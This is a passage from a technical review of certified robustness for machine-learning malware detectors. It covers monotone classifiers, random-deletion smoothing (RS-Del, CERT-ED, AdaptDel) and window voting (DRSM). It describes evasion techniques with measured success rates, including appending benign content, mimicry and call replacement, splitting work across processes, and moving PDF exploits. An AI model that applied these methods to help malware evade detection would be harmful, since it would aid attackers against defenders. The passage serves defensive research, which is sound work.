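This attack left the original file intact inside the new one, so the original was a subsequence of the new file. A detector guaranteed to withstand unlimited insertion would still have flagged the modified version of every file it had flagged.

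The new program's bytes came before the malware, so they could have shifted it across MalConv's fixed 500-byte windows. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ceschin and colleagues report that adding 10,000 or more strings from benign files to the end of the malware also significantly affected all three detectors. Appended data doesn't move the malware relative to the windows, but it does replace padding, and Fleshman and colleagues had already found that padding counted as slightly malicious in their network.

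The detector's output layer may be another cause. Ceschin and colleagues describe separate outputs for malware and benign software, with non-negative weights throughout. If r is the list of pooled signals, u the weights for the malware output and v the weights for the benign one, the verdict depends on

(u − v) · r + constant.

Even if every weight in u and v is non-negative, some entries of u − v can be negative. Adding content that raises the signals corresponding to those negative entries then makes the file look more benign. If the competition's detector worked this way, it was not monotone, despite its name.

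In 2021, Lucas and colleagues similarly found that networks with non-negative weights in the last layer were as vulnerable to appended bytes as ordinary networks, but they gave no figures.

The competition's version was also a poor detector. It flagged 88% of the programs in a fresh Windows installation as malware, but only 55% of the unpacked malware in the packing test. The contestants' success is good evidence that this implementation lacked the guarantee, but weak evidence about monotone detectors that satisfy the conditions of the proof.

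Simple signatures worked better against some of these attacks. MRG Effitas notes that appended data rarely fools a traditional antivirus engine. A signature that searches the whole file for a run of bytes still matches wherever the attacker adds material, as long as the run stays intact. Combining methods also worked well in a later competition run by Microsoft, where the winning defence used several different classifiers and a component that tracked earlier submissions (*Against All Odds*, 2020).

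### Mimicry and equivalent calls

Changes to a trace are harder to automate because the program has to behave differently when it runs. Researchers first studied them as attacks on intrusion detection systems, which monitor a trusted program's calls for signs that someone has taken it over. In 2002, Wagner and Soto described mimicry attacks, in which the attacker makes malicious activity resemble the program's normal behaviour by adding calls that have no effect or replacing some calls with equivalent ones.

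Adding calls may not be enough to evade a detector. Suppose a detector has learned which pairs of adjacent calls a benign backup tool makes, and flags any trace that contains an unfamiliar pair. The familiar pairs are (open, read), (read, time), (time, encrypt) and (encrypt, write). The toy trace contains two unfamiliar pairs, (read, encrypt) and (write, remove). Inserting "time" between "read" and "encrypt" replaces the first with two familiar pairs. No insertion can fix the second, because the backup tool never calls "remove", so any pair containing it is unfamiliar.

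The attacker has to get rid of "remove", and can do so by writing over the original document. The new trace is

(open, read, time, encrypt, write),

in which every pair is familiar. It is one insertion and one deletion away from the original. The attacker needs to know what the detector considers normal, and has to find a way to do the damage within those limits.

*Tarallo* points out that mimicry attacks targeted simpler systems than today's neural detectors, such as those that compared behaviour with a record of benign runs. Their success against those systems shows that attackers have been able to replace calls for more than two decades, but we can't infer from it how often these attacks would evade a modern detector.

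Some detectors use a dependency graph instead of a sequence. The graph records which calls depend on others, such as a write that uses the file handle returned by an earlier "open". Inserting unrelated calls or reordering independent ones doesn't break these links. Ming and colleagues therefore developed replacement attacks against these detectors, which replace the original calls and dependencies in the graph with different ones that have the same effect.

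Wang and colleagues give the clearest figures on replacement in this area, though these come from lists of imported functions, not traces. They merged interchangeable functions to counter replacement.

Canali and colleagues used a stronger form of merging for traces by grouping system calls into broader actions. For example, reading a file takes at least one call to open it and another to read it. A detector given only the action may be unaffected if the attacker switches to a different combination of calls in the same group. However, this grouping discards much of the information in the trace. A detector using runs of consecutive actions without their arguments caught 0.4% of malware when it wrongly flagged 1% of benign applications. Including the arguments recovers much of that information, but an attacker may be able to change them as well.

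Their results also give some idea of how much an attacker would have to delete. For the detector built from unordered sets of actions with arguments, raising the number of patterns a program had to match from 1 to 1,000 reduced the detection rate by less than 2.5%, so nearly all the malware it caught matched at least 1,000 patterns.

That looks like a large safety margin, but the patterns overlap. Suppose a malware trace has 21 distinct actions and only one of them, opening a particular file, never occurs in benign programs. The number of sets of four actions that include that one is

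C(20, 3) = 1,140.

Many patterns for detecting malware could depend on the same file access, and an attacker would break all of them by removing or renaming it. A large number of matches therefore shows robustness to deletion only if the matches depend on different actions.

### Splitting a trace between processes

An attacker can also keep every call but divide the calls among several processes, so that no single trace contains them all. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues list this as "process chopping" among the published methods for altering malware.

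Suppose one process opens the document, reads it and encrypts the contents, then passes the result to another that writes it out and removes the original. The traces are

- open, read, encrypt, send
- receive, write, remove

When malware splits its work between two processes, a detector that examines each trace separately finds neither the sequence (read, encrypt, write) nor the sequence (encrypt, remove), although the processes together do everything the original did. Each trace looks like the original with some calls deleted and a little communication added.

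Splitting malware across processes evades detection based on any forbidden subsequence of two or more calls, if the attacker can separate those calls. If the attacker could give every call its own process, the detector would have to decide from single calls, such as "encrypt", that are also common in benign programs. But the processes have to share files and data and wait for one another, which takes development work, slows the malware and adds calls that may look suspicious.

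The defender can respond by joining the traces of related processes in the order in which the calls occurred. If the processes take turns, the joined trace is

(open, read, encrypt, send, receive, write, remove),

which contains the original trace as a subsequence. Splitting then becomes insertion, and a monotone detector covers it. If the processes run at the same time, independent calls may also change places.

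It is hard to know which traces to join. Processes that start one another are easy to link, but an attacker may get an unrelated program to do part of the work. Joining every trace on the computer would catch this, but it would also cause many false alarms, because a monotone detector's score never falls as the trace grows, and one harmless program could supply the "encrypt" while another supplied the "remove".

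### Reordering independent calls

A reordering attack keeps all the operations in the sequence but changes their order. For example, the toy program might remove the document before it encrypts the copy in memory. The attacker's main difficulty is working out which operations depend on one another.

In-place randomisation, which reorders machine instructions, provides some evidence that safe reordering takes extra computation. The tool must build a graph of the dependencies within each function, and the time this takes can grow with the square of the number of instructions. This is one reason the technique took about 16 times as long as Disp. The attack also replaced instructions and changed registers, so its 52% success rate doesn't measure the effect of reordering alone. It kept system calls in their original order, so the result isn't evidence about traces.

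Reordering a trace does not affect a detector that ignores order altogether. In Canali and colleagues' tests, unordered sets of actions with arguments caught almost as much malware as ordered patterns did. If the gap is also small for current malware, detectors that record arguments can ignore order and still catch almost as much. Detectors that depend on runs of adjacent calls are more vulnerable to reordering, since one swap can break several runs at once.

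### Monotone PDF classifiers and moved exploits

The most direct evidence on how monotone detectors perform against deletion comes from PDF malware. Chen and colleagues trained PDF classifiers to be provably robust to insertion, deletion or both, and compared them with monotone classifiers.

A PDF file has a tree structure, with branches under the root for content such as the pages, the metadata, and actions that run when the file opens. The classifiers used 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular path exists in the tree. Their input was therefore a set rather than a sequence, but the effect of removing evidence matters for both.

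Chen and colleagues measured the distance between two files by the number of branches directly under the root that differ. Adding a thousand pages counts as a distance of one, because all the pages belong to the same branch. At distance one, a deletion attack can remove part or all of one branch, and an insertion attack can add anything to one branch. There are 42 branches, so insertion at distance 42 is unlimited. Even at distance one, there are far too many possible files to check individually, because the pages branch alone has 1,195 features and so up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

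To prove robustness, the researchers let each feature that the attacker can change take any value between 0 and 1, then calculated the range of outputs that the network could produce. If the whole range falls on the malware side, no change in the neighbourhood can alter the verdict. They used the same calculation in training, which minimised

L(y, f(x)) + max over x′ in N(x) of L(y, f(x′)),

where L measures the error on a file with true label y. The first term rewards accuracy on the original file, and the second penalises the worst result in its neighbourhood. The training software uses the calculated range to put an upper limit on the second term.

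The table shows the share of malicious test files for which each classifier's verdict was proved correct throughout the neighbourhood. The monotone classifier is a set of 100 boosted trees, and the others are neural networks.

| Classifier | False alarms | Deletion, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Insertion, one branch | Insertion, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
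| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Trained on one-branch deletion and insertion | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Trained on those and unlimited insertion | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

The ordinary network probably treats normal document content as evidence that a file is benign, so adding such content evades detection, while deleting content rarely does. The monotone trees can't treat any content as evidence that a file is benign. They rely on evidence of malware, so an attacker who deletes that evidence can evade them.

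The low figures for deletion don't prove that real malware can evade detection this way. The neighbourhood includes files from which the attacker has deleted the exploit itself, and it does no harm if the detector calls those benign. One attack on the monotone trees used full knowledge of the model to find the smallest change to each file's features that would alter the verdict. It succeeded for all 3,416 malicious test files with no more than 15 feature changes each. But when Chen and colleagues turned a sample of the results back into real PDFs, none was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the exploit from every one.

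The evidence so far supports the claim that malware can't delete behaviour, but Chen and colleagues also let the attacker move the exploit to another place in the document that would trigger it. This removes the path the detector relied on, while the exploit still runs. They used a sandbox to check that the files remained malicious.

A single move reduced the share of files the monotone trees detected to 29.7%. With up to ten feature changes, every file evaded them. The attacker knew the model's scores and the kind of defence it used, but not its internal parameters. The monotone guarantee still held, but it doesn't cover an attack that deletes in one place and inserts in another.

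The networks trained on both deletion and insertion were harder to evade. An attack designed for the network trained on one-branch deletion and insertion had to change at least 263 features to evade it. This figure exaggerates the attacker's effort, because adding a single branch from a benign document can change hundreds of features at once. The number of separate modifications is a fairer measure, and evading the network took up to 3.7 times as many as evading the monotone trees. With enough modifications, an earlier version of the attack evaded the network with every file.

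The network that also trained on unlimited insertion did best, still detecting 44% of the files after three weeks of attacks that combined moves with scattered insertions and deletions. On this data, at least, training against deletion as well as insertion gave much better protection against moved exploits, with a false alarm rate close to that of the monotone trees (1.89% against 1.78%). However, the search got stuck before it finished, and a better one might have found ways to disguise the remaining files.

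Another attack, which none of the trained properties covered, put malicious content into a benign PDF. The monotone trees detected 48.8% of 250 such files and the best network detected 50.8%, a difference of five files, which is too small to show an advantage for either.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The monotone models were trees and the rest were neural networks, so the type of model may account for some of the difference. The data came from an old public collection that is much easier to classify than the malware that Incer and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues used, and the ordinary network was 99.95% accurate on it.

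Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that needs no calculation inside the network. It makes copies of the file, each with one branch removed, and flags the file if the classifier labels any copy malicious. If the attacker has added one whole branch, one of the copies is the original file. The defence gave proofs for 99.97% of malicious files against insertion in one branch and 97.22% against deletion from one branch. With deletions from two branches, the share fell to 7.43%, and with unlimited insertion it was zero.

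## Certificates for a limited number of edits from random deletion

Chen and colleagues' simpler PDF defence classified copies of a file that each had one branch missing. Random deletion applies a similar idea to sequences. It classifies thousands of copies, each with elements deleted at random, and takes a vote. A few edits have limited influence on the vote because many of the copies contain none of the edited elements. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues used this to certify sequence classifiers against insertion, deletion and substitution together, which they say nobody had done before.

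The method is a form of randomized smoothing, which replaces the output of an existing classifier (the base classifier) on an input with its most common output on randomly altered copies of that input. For images, the alteration is usually numerical noise. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that smoothing works with any architecture because it needs no access to the classifier's internals, but that it can take about 2,000 runs of the classifier for each input.

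### Voting on thinned copies

RS-Del independently deletes each element of the sequence with probability p and keeps the rest in order. With p = 0.5, copies of the toy trace (open, read, encrypt, write, remove) might be (read, write) or (open, encrypt, remove). For files, p is much higher. With p = 0.995, a copy of a 1 MB file has about 5,000 bytes.

Write μ for the probability that the base classifier flags a random copy of x as malicious. The smoothed detector flags x if μ is at least a threshold ν, normally 0.5. Computing μ exactly would mean going through all 2ⁿ ways to thin an n-element sequence, so RS-Del estimates it:

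1. Make 1,000 thinned copies of the input, classify each one and take the majority label.
2. Make another 4,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the label's true share of the vote that holds with 95% confidence.
4. If the bound is below the threshold, abstain. Otherwise, use the bound in place of μ to calculate the certified radius.

A conventionally trained classifier generally does badly on files with random deletions, so Huang and colleagues trained their base classifier, a version of MalConv, on such files.

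### Why deletion alone covers every kind of edit

Random deletion protects against an attacker who inserts or replaces elements because it sometimes removes every element in which the original and altered sequences differ. The remaining sequence could then have come from either one, so the base classifier has to give the same output in both cases.

Suppose the attacker inserts r elements into x to make x̄. Thinning deletes all r of them with probability pʳ. When that happens, the result is an ordinary thinned copy of x, which the base classifier flags with probability μ. Even if it calls every other copy benign,

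μ(x̄) ≥ pʳμ.

Now suppose the attacker deletes r elements instead. Thinning the original x removes those same elements with probability pʳ and leaves a thinned copy of x̄. The share of benign-looking copies of x, which is 1 − μ, must therefore be at least pʳ(1 − μ(x̄)). Rearranging gives

μ(x̄) ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ.

A substitution removes one element and adds another, so we can handle a mixture of edits by applying these two bounds in turn. Say the edits remove a of the original elements and add b new ones. Removing the a elements leaves a shorter sequence, to which the deletion bound applies. Adding the b elements then multiplies the result by at least p^b:

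μ(x̄) ≥ p^b (1 − (1 − μ)/p^a).

With r edits in total, neither a nor b can exceed r. The right-hand side is smallest when both equal r, which means that every edit is a substitution. In that case

μ(x̄) ≥ μ − 1 + pʳ.

Huang and colleagues reach the same result using the longest subsequence that x and x̄ share. The standard proof for randomized smoothing finds the exact worst case over all possible base classifiers, but they could not carry it out for edit distance. Their bound for mixed edits is valid but may be pessimistic.

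The certificate holds as long as the bound stays at or above ν. The table gives the solution for r and an example with p = 0.995, μ = 0.98 and ν = 0.5. Radii are rounded down to whole numbers.

| Attacker's edits | Malware share after r edits is at least | Certified radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | pʳμ | log(ν/μ) / log p | 134 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ | log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p | 642 |
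| Any mixture | μ − 1 + pʳ | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p | 130 |

Assuming an insertion-only adversary raises the radius only from 130 to 134, so a defender who uses random deletion with a majority vote gains almost nothing by ruling out deletion and substitution. A monotone detector, by contrast, has an unlimited guarantee under that assumption and none without it.

Insertions are so damaging because the proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. After 135 insertions, about 49% of the copies contain at least one inserted byte. If the base classifier labels all of those copies benign, the malware share drops just below half. A classifier would do this if it labelled as benign every copy containing a particular byte value that is absent from the original file. No better bound for insertions is possible without knowing more about the base classifier.

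Deletions are less damaging because a file can only get 98% of the vote if it has much more evidence than a majority requires. Suppose the base classifier flags any copy that contains at least one of the file's 781 telltale bytes. Thinning removes all of them about 2% of the time, so μ is 0.98. The vote falls below half only when 138 or fewer remain, so the attacker has to delete at least 643. Evidence that occurs only once is useless to this detector, since any given byte appears in only one copy in 200.

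With a monotone base classifier, insertions could never reduce the vote for malware, because thinning a lengthened input keeps everything that the same deletions would have left of the original. Only removed elements would count against the radius, so the detector in the example would tolerate any number of insertions combined with up to 642 deletions or substitutions. Huang and colleagues did not test random deletion with a monotone classifier, and MalConv is not monotone. The difficulty would probably be accuracy. At p = 99.5%, a forbidden pattern of three particular bytes survives in about one copy in eight million, so malware would have to contain such patterns many times over to be detected.

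### Which way to count the edits

The *RS-Del* paper also lists a formula for each set of permitted edits, but its entries for insertion and deletion are swapped relative to the table above. A reader who took "insertion" there to mean the attacker's insertions would certify the example file against 642 insertions, when 135 can be enough to evade detection.

The entries look swapped because the paper defines its neighbourhood by the edits that turn the altered sequence x̄ back into x, so an element the attacker inserted counts as a deletion. Elsewhere, when it describes the attacker, the paper counts edits from x to x̄. *AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues, marks the direction with an arrow from x to x̄. At a constant deletion rate, its bound gives pʳμ after r insertions (apart from a negligible correction), which confirms the table above. The formula for any mixture of edits is the same in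 both directions, so the difference in direction does not affect the radii published for malware.

A detector may receive a file that someone has already altered, so its operator also wants to know what verdict the original would have got. Counting backwards answers this question. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible originals the inverse ball, and note that insertion and deletion swap roles in it. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) sets up its certificate for text in this way.

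Suppose 98% of the copies of a received file look benign. If the detector would have flagged the original, at least half of the original's copies looked malicious, and after r insertions the malicious share would still be at least pʳ/2. That share is only 2% here, so the attacker must have inserted more than 642 elements. The radius for any mixture of edits is still 130, so assuming insertion only makes the radius much larger. But an attacker can stop as soon as the detector labels the file benign. Such a file has a benign share barely above half and a radius close to zero, so this certificate helps only if the defender treats benign verdicts with small radii as suspicious.

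### Radii on real files

Huang and colleagues used two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public repository with benign files from a Windows 7 installation with over 300 software packages. VTFeed is about four times as large and comes from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal in 2020. The researchers labelled a VTFeed file malicious if at least 40 of 68 engines flagged it and benign if none did, and excluded the rest. They set every detector to a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The table shows accuracy on unaltered files and the median certified radius for any mixture of edits.

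| Collection | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius | Share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.03% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.06% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.23% |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – | – |
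| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.01% |

On Sleipnir2, a deletion rate of 99.5% gives a median radius of 137 bytes and lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. It is surprising that a detector can work at all when each copy is missing 199 of every 200 bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the base classifier may rely on evidence that survives deletion, such as file size or how often each byte value occurs, or on evidence that appears in many places in the file.

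On VTFeed, a deletion rate of 99% gives a 68-byte radius but lowers accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than one point on Sleipnir2. The false alarm rate was fixed at 0.5% and half the files were malicious, so the detector must have missed roughly a quarter of the malware. There are no VTFeed results at 99.5%, partly because the collection's terms of use did not allow it on the computing cluster that ran most of the experiments.

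The certified radius is limited even when the detector flags every copy. In that case μ is 1 and the formula gives log ν / log p, which is 138 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%. The median radius is only one byte less, so at least half the files had a nearly unanimous vote. A better base classifier could therefore improve accuracy, but raising the median radius by more than a byte would require a higher deletion rate.

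The required deletion rate soon becomes impractical as the edits get larger. To cover 17.2 KB of arbitrary edits with a majority vote, the detector would have to delete about 99.996% of each file, leaving some 40 bytes per megabyte. To cover 2.1 MB, it would have to leave less than one byte per megabyte on average.

A radius of 137 bytes is still useful, because smaller changes can defeat some defences. Huang and colleagues tested a set of signatures for YARA, a tool widely used by analysts, and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the signature. An attacker could therefore evade most of those signatures with fewer than 128 edits. A certificate with a radius of 137 bytes rules out evading the smoothed detector with changes that small.

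Smoothing is also slow. Thinning and classifying 1,000 copies of a 1 MB file took about nine seconds on a desktop computer, nearly all of it spent making the copies. Certifying the VTFeed test files took 500 hours, or about a minute per file. The ordinary detector took four minutes in total. Huang and colleagues had not optimised the software, so thinning on a graphics processor or in parallel could be faster.

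Zargarbashi and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation. They first measure, on a sample of unaltered inputs, how often a quick test would certify a verdict that an attacker could have changed. They then make the test strict enough to keep the average rate of these mistakes below a chosen level, such as 5%. On images, this reduced the certification step from 1,950 runs of the classifier to one, though it certified 56% of inputs instead of 70%. The guarantee is an average over unaltered inputs that resemble the sample, so it offers no assurance about any particular file. It also suits malware poorly, because malware writers keep producing new kinds.

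### Protecting malicious verdicts more than benign ones

With the threshold ν at 0.5, the certificate protects benign and malicious verdicts equally, but attackers rarely want a benign file flagged. Huang and colleagues therefore lower ν, so the detector flags a file even if only a small share of its copies look malicious. To avoid extra false alarms, they make the base classifier less likely to flag each copy. The table gives results for Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

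| Threshold ν | Malware missed | Median radius, malware | Median radius, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 bytes | 1 byte |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 bytes | 0 bytes |

The radius for malware more than quadruples, with almost no change in the amount of malware missed, but benign verdicts become very easy to overturn. For most purposes this is a good trade-off, and it makes the guarantee more like the one-sided guarantee of a monotone detector. It also weakens the certificates for received files described above, because those apply to benign verdicts.

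Lowering the threshold ν eventually stops helping. The radius depends on 1 + ν − μ, where μ is the lower bound on the share of copies classified as malware, so once ν is smaller than 1 − μ, the copies classified as benign affect the radius more than the threshold does. A stricter base classifier also classifies more copies as benign. The median radii imply that μ is above 99% at a threshold of 50%, about 96% at 1% and about 93% at 0.5%.

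Assuming that the attacker can only insert increases the certified radius more at low thresholds. With ν = 0.01 and μ = 0.956, the radius is 909 for insertions alone, 621 for deletions alone and 582 for any mixture of edits, matching the median radius in the paper. The paper's list of formulas mistakenly gives 909 for an attacker who can both insert and delete, even though deletions alone can succeed beyond 621. The correct radius is the smaller of the two, 621. At a threshold of 0.5, the insertion radius is always the smaller one, so the mistake has no effect.

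Even 900 bytes is very little compared with the thousands that leading attacks usually change, a criticism that Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) make of RS-Del in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*.

### Attacks on the smoothed detector

A detector may resist attacks that its certificate does not cover, so Huang and colleagues also tested RS-Del against five published attacks. HField changes header fields that do not affect how the program runs, and HDOS changes part of an old header that modern Windows ignores. Slack overwrites unused bytes in the file with bytes the attacker chooses. Disp moves code, and GAMMA adds sections from benign programs.

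The attacks targeted 500 files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. Each attack ran five times per file, with up to 200 steps per run, and counted as successful if any run evaded detection. The table gives attack success rates. "Scores" means the attacker could see only the detector's confidence scores. The size given for Disp covers both versions of the attack.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Median change | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, smoothed |
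|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Scores | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| HDOS | Scores | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disp | Scores | 17.2 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Disp | Full knowledge | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack | Full knowledge | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA | Scores | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Of these published attacks, only HDOS and HField are small enough for a certificate to cover, and they posed almost no threat to the ordinary detector. HDOS never evaded it, and HField did so with at most 1% of files.

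The attacks that worked changed at least 17 KB, and smoothing had mixed effects on them. It reduced the success rate of Disp with full knowledge by 17 to 20 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Slack's success rate fell on VTFeed but rose from 57.9% to 85.3% on Sleipnir2. GAMMA's success rate fell on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76.2% to 100% on VTFeed.

GAMMA's lower success rate on Sleipnir2 overstates the protection from smoothing. Huang and colleagues also ran every attack against the ordinary detector and tested the resulting files on the smoothed one. Most attacks succeeded 3% of the time or less, but the files GAMMA had prepared for the ordinary detector evaded the smoothed one 99.6% of the time on Sleipnir2 and 100% on VTFeed. An attacker could use those files, so smoothing gave essentially no protection against GAMMA on either collection.

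Huang and colleagues suggest that Slack and GAMMA overwhelm the signs of malware, much as good words do in spam. Random deletion does not prevent this because it preserves proportions. If nine-tenths of an altered file is benign padding, about nine-tenths of each copy will still be padding after deletion. A base classifier that relies on how often each byte value occurs will misclassify the copies for the same reason it would misclassify the whole file.

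The zeros for the score-only version of Disp are also weak evidence. In the experiments by Lucas and colleagues, that version evaded an ordinary MalConv with 95% of files, but here it succeeded with at most 10.9%. The limit of 200 steps may have been too low for this attack. If so, the test is a poor measure of what an attacker allowed more steps could do.

The researchers tested these attacks against a weaker form of smoothing than the one behind the 137-byte radius. To limit computation, they used a deletion rate of 97% and took the vote over only 100 copies. This made the largest possible radius 22 bytes, too small to cover the typical HDOS attack. More deletion might have stopped more attacks, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

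The attacks with full knowledge also needed adapting, because they calculate how each byte affects the detector's score, which is impossible when the detector only counts votes. Huang and colleagues let these attacks use the average of the base classifier's scores instead, and applied the thinning after the network had turned each byte into numbers. A better adaptation might succeed more often.

### CERT-ED and deletion rates that depend on length

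Later work on random deletion has dealt with text instead of malware. CERT-ED extends the certificate to classifiers with more than two labels, using a lower bound μ on the winning label's share and an upper bound μ′ on the runner-up's. The radius for any mixture of edits is

log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p,

rounded down. With two labels, μ′ = 1 − μ and this is the RS-Del formula at a threshold of 0.5. The extension would allow a certificate for a detector that sorts malware into families, although Huang and colleagues tested only English text.

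They treated each word as one element and used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as the base classifier. The table shows their main results.

| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
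| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

Spam messages and film reviews are about equally long and had the same deletion rate, but the median radius for spam is three times as large. A deletion rate of 90% allows a radius of at most six words. A spam message has many suspicious words, whereas the verdict on a review can depend on one "not", which random deletion removes from most copies. Malware detection on a given collection could resemble either task, depending on how widely the evidence is spread through the files.

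Against attacks that replace words or change characters, CERT-ED was more robust than a method that masks words instead of deleting them. Results were mixed for two attacks that also insert words. On news topics, for example, accuracy under one of them was 67.9% with deletion and 77.3% with masking. Huang and colleagues attribute CERT-ED's weaker results to its speed. It runs about three times as fast as masking, so in the ten minutes allowed for each attack, the attacker made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against masking. The comparison therefore does not show which method would be more robust to the same number of queries.

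Both RS-Del and CERT-ED apply one deletion rate to every input. A rate that leaves enough of a short text to classify leaves more than necessary of a long one, which wastes some of the possible radius. AdaptDel makes the rate depend on the length n:

p(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n),

where p₀ is a minimum rate. Above a certain length, every copy keeps about k elements, however long the input is. With p₀ = 90% and k = 22, a 220-word message loses 90% of its words and a 1,000-word message loses 97.8%. For substitutions, which leave the length unchanged, this raises the largest possible radius for the longer message from 6 words to about 31.

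Insertions and deletions make the proof harder because they change the sequence's length and therefore the deletion rate. The same thinned copy can come from x or x̄, but the ratio of the two probabilities is no longer fixed and depends on how many elements the copy keeps. A worst-case base classifier would flag the copies whose probability falls by the largest factor after the attack.

Huang and colleagues find this worst case by treating it as a knapsack problem. Each possible copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original and whose value is its probability under the altered version. They look for the collection with the smallest total value whose total weight is enough to account for the observed vote. Taking copies in order of value per unit of weight gives a valid bound. The algorithm then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions totalling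 r edits, and increases r until one combination could change the verdict.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts inputs into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. In tests on four text collections, the two versions increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by no more than two points compared with fixed-rate methods.

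Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional word in the radius multiplies the number of texts covered by more than a million, so this growth corresponds to an increase in radius of only about five words.

Nobody has yet reported a test of AdaptDel on malware. Program files vary in length far more than reviews or emails do, so there is more to gain from adjusting the deletion rate to length. But an attacker can make a program much longer. With a fixed deletion rate of 99.5%, a 1 MB malware file contributes about 5,000 bytes to each copy, whatever the attacker adds. If the rate rises to keep every copy at 5,000 bytes, adding 1 MB of benign content halves the malware's contribution. AdaptDel's certificate accounts for this within its radius, but attacks as large as GAMMA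 would fall far outside that radius, where the adjustment could make evasion easier.

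## Other certificates with a limited budget, and the edits each covers

Random deletion certifies against a limited number of single-element edits, wherever they fall in the file. The attacks that beat it changed thousands of bytes, usually in a few large blocks. Other certified defences therefore limit different quantities, such as the number of places where a file changes or the number of elements an attacker adds. Some of these budgets allow changes of 100 KB or more, but each fails to cover some very small edit.

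| Method | What the budget limits | A small edit outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on windows | Windows whose contents change | Inserting one byte near the start of a section |
| Scores that change slowly | Single-element edits, usually one or two | Replacing a short word letter by letter |
| Random shuffling | Total distance that elements move | Replacing one element |
| Erasing and checking | Elements inserted | Replacing one element |
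| Noise on features | Distance between feature vectors | Appending one byte |

### Voting on windows of a file

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts a file into equal, non-overlapping windows. A version of MalConv classifies each window separately, and the majority vote determines the file's label. The method adapts a defence for image classifiers against attacks that alter one patch of an image. A block of altered bytes can only change the votes of the windows it touches. The detector classifies every window instead of a random sample, so the vote count is exact and the certificate holds with certainty.

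Suppose the attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes and each window holds w bytes. The block touches at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the block may start partway through a window. Each window that switches from malicious to benign takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead shrinks by two. If n_m windows vote malicious and n_b vote benign, and the detector treats a tie as malware, the verdict is safe when

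n_m − n_b ≥ 2Δ.

If a 2 MB file is cut into 20 windows of 100 KB, with 14 classified as malicious and 6 as benign, the lead is 8. The certificate therefore allows Δ = 4, which covers changes to any single block of up to 300 KB. In the worst case the vote is 10–10, and the detector still flags the file. The certificate can cover changes this large only because they must be in one block. Five altered bytes, one in each of five malicious windows, could change the vote to 9–11.

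Saha and colleagues tested the method on recent programs from public download sites and on malware collected at the same time. The last column gives the share of test files that the detector labelled correctly and certified against one block no longer than a window.

| Windows in 2 MB | Approximate window size | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | – | 98.6% | – |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
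| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

The certified shares are low partly because the detector ignores windows that contain only padding. With 256 KB windows, a file of 768 KB or less has at most three votes. The smallest certificate requires a lead of four, so such a file gets none, even against two altered bytes on either side of a boundary. Smaller windows give more files enough votes, but each window then holds less evidence and accuracy falls.

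### When an insertion moves the rest of the file

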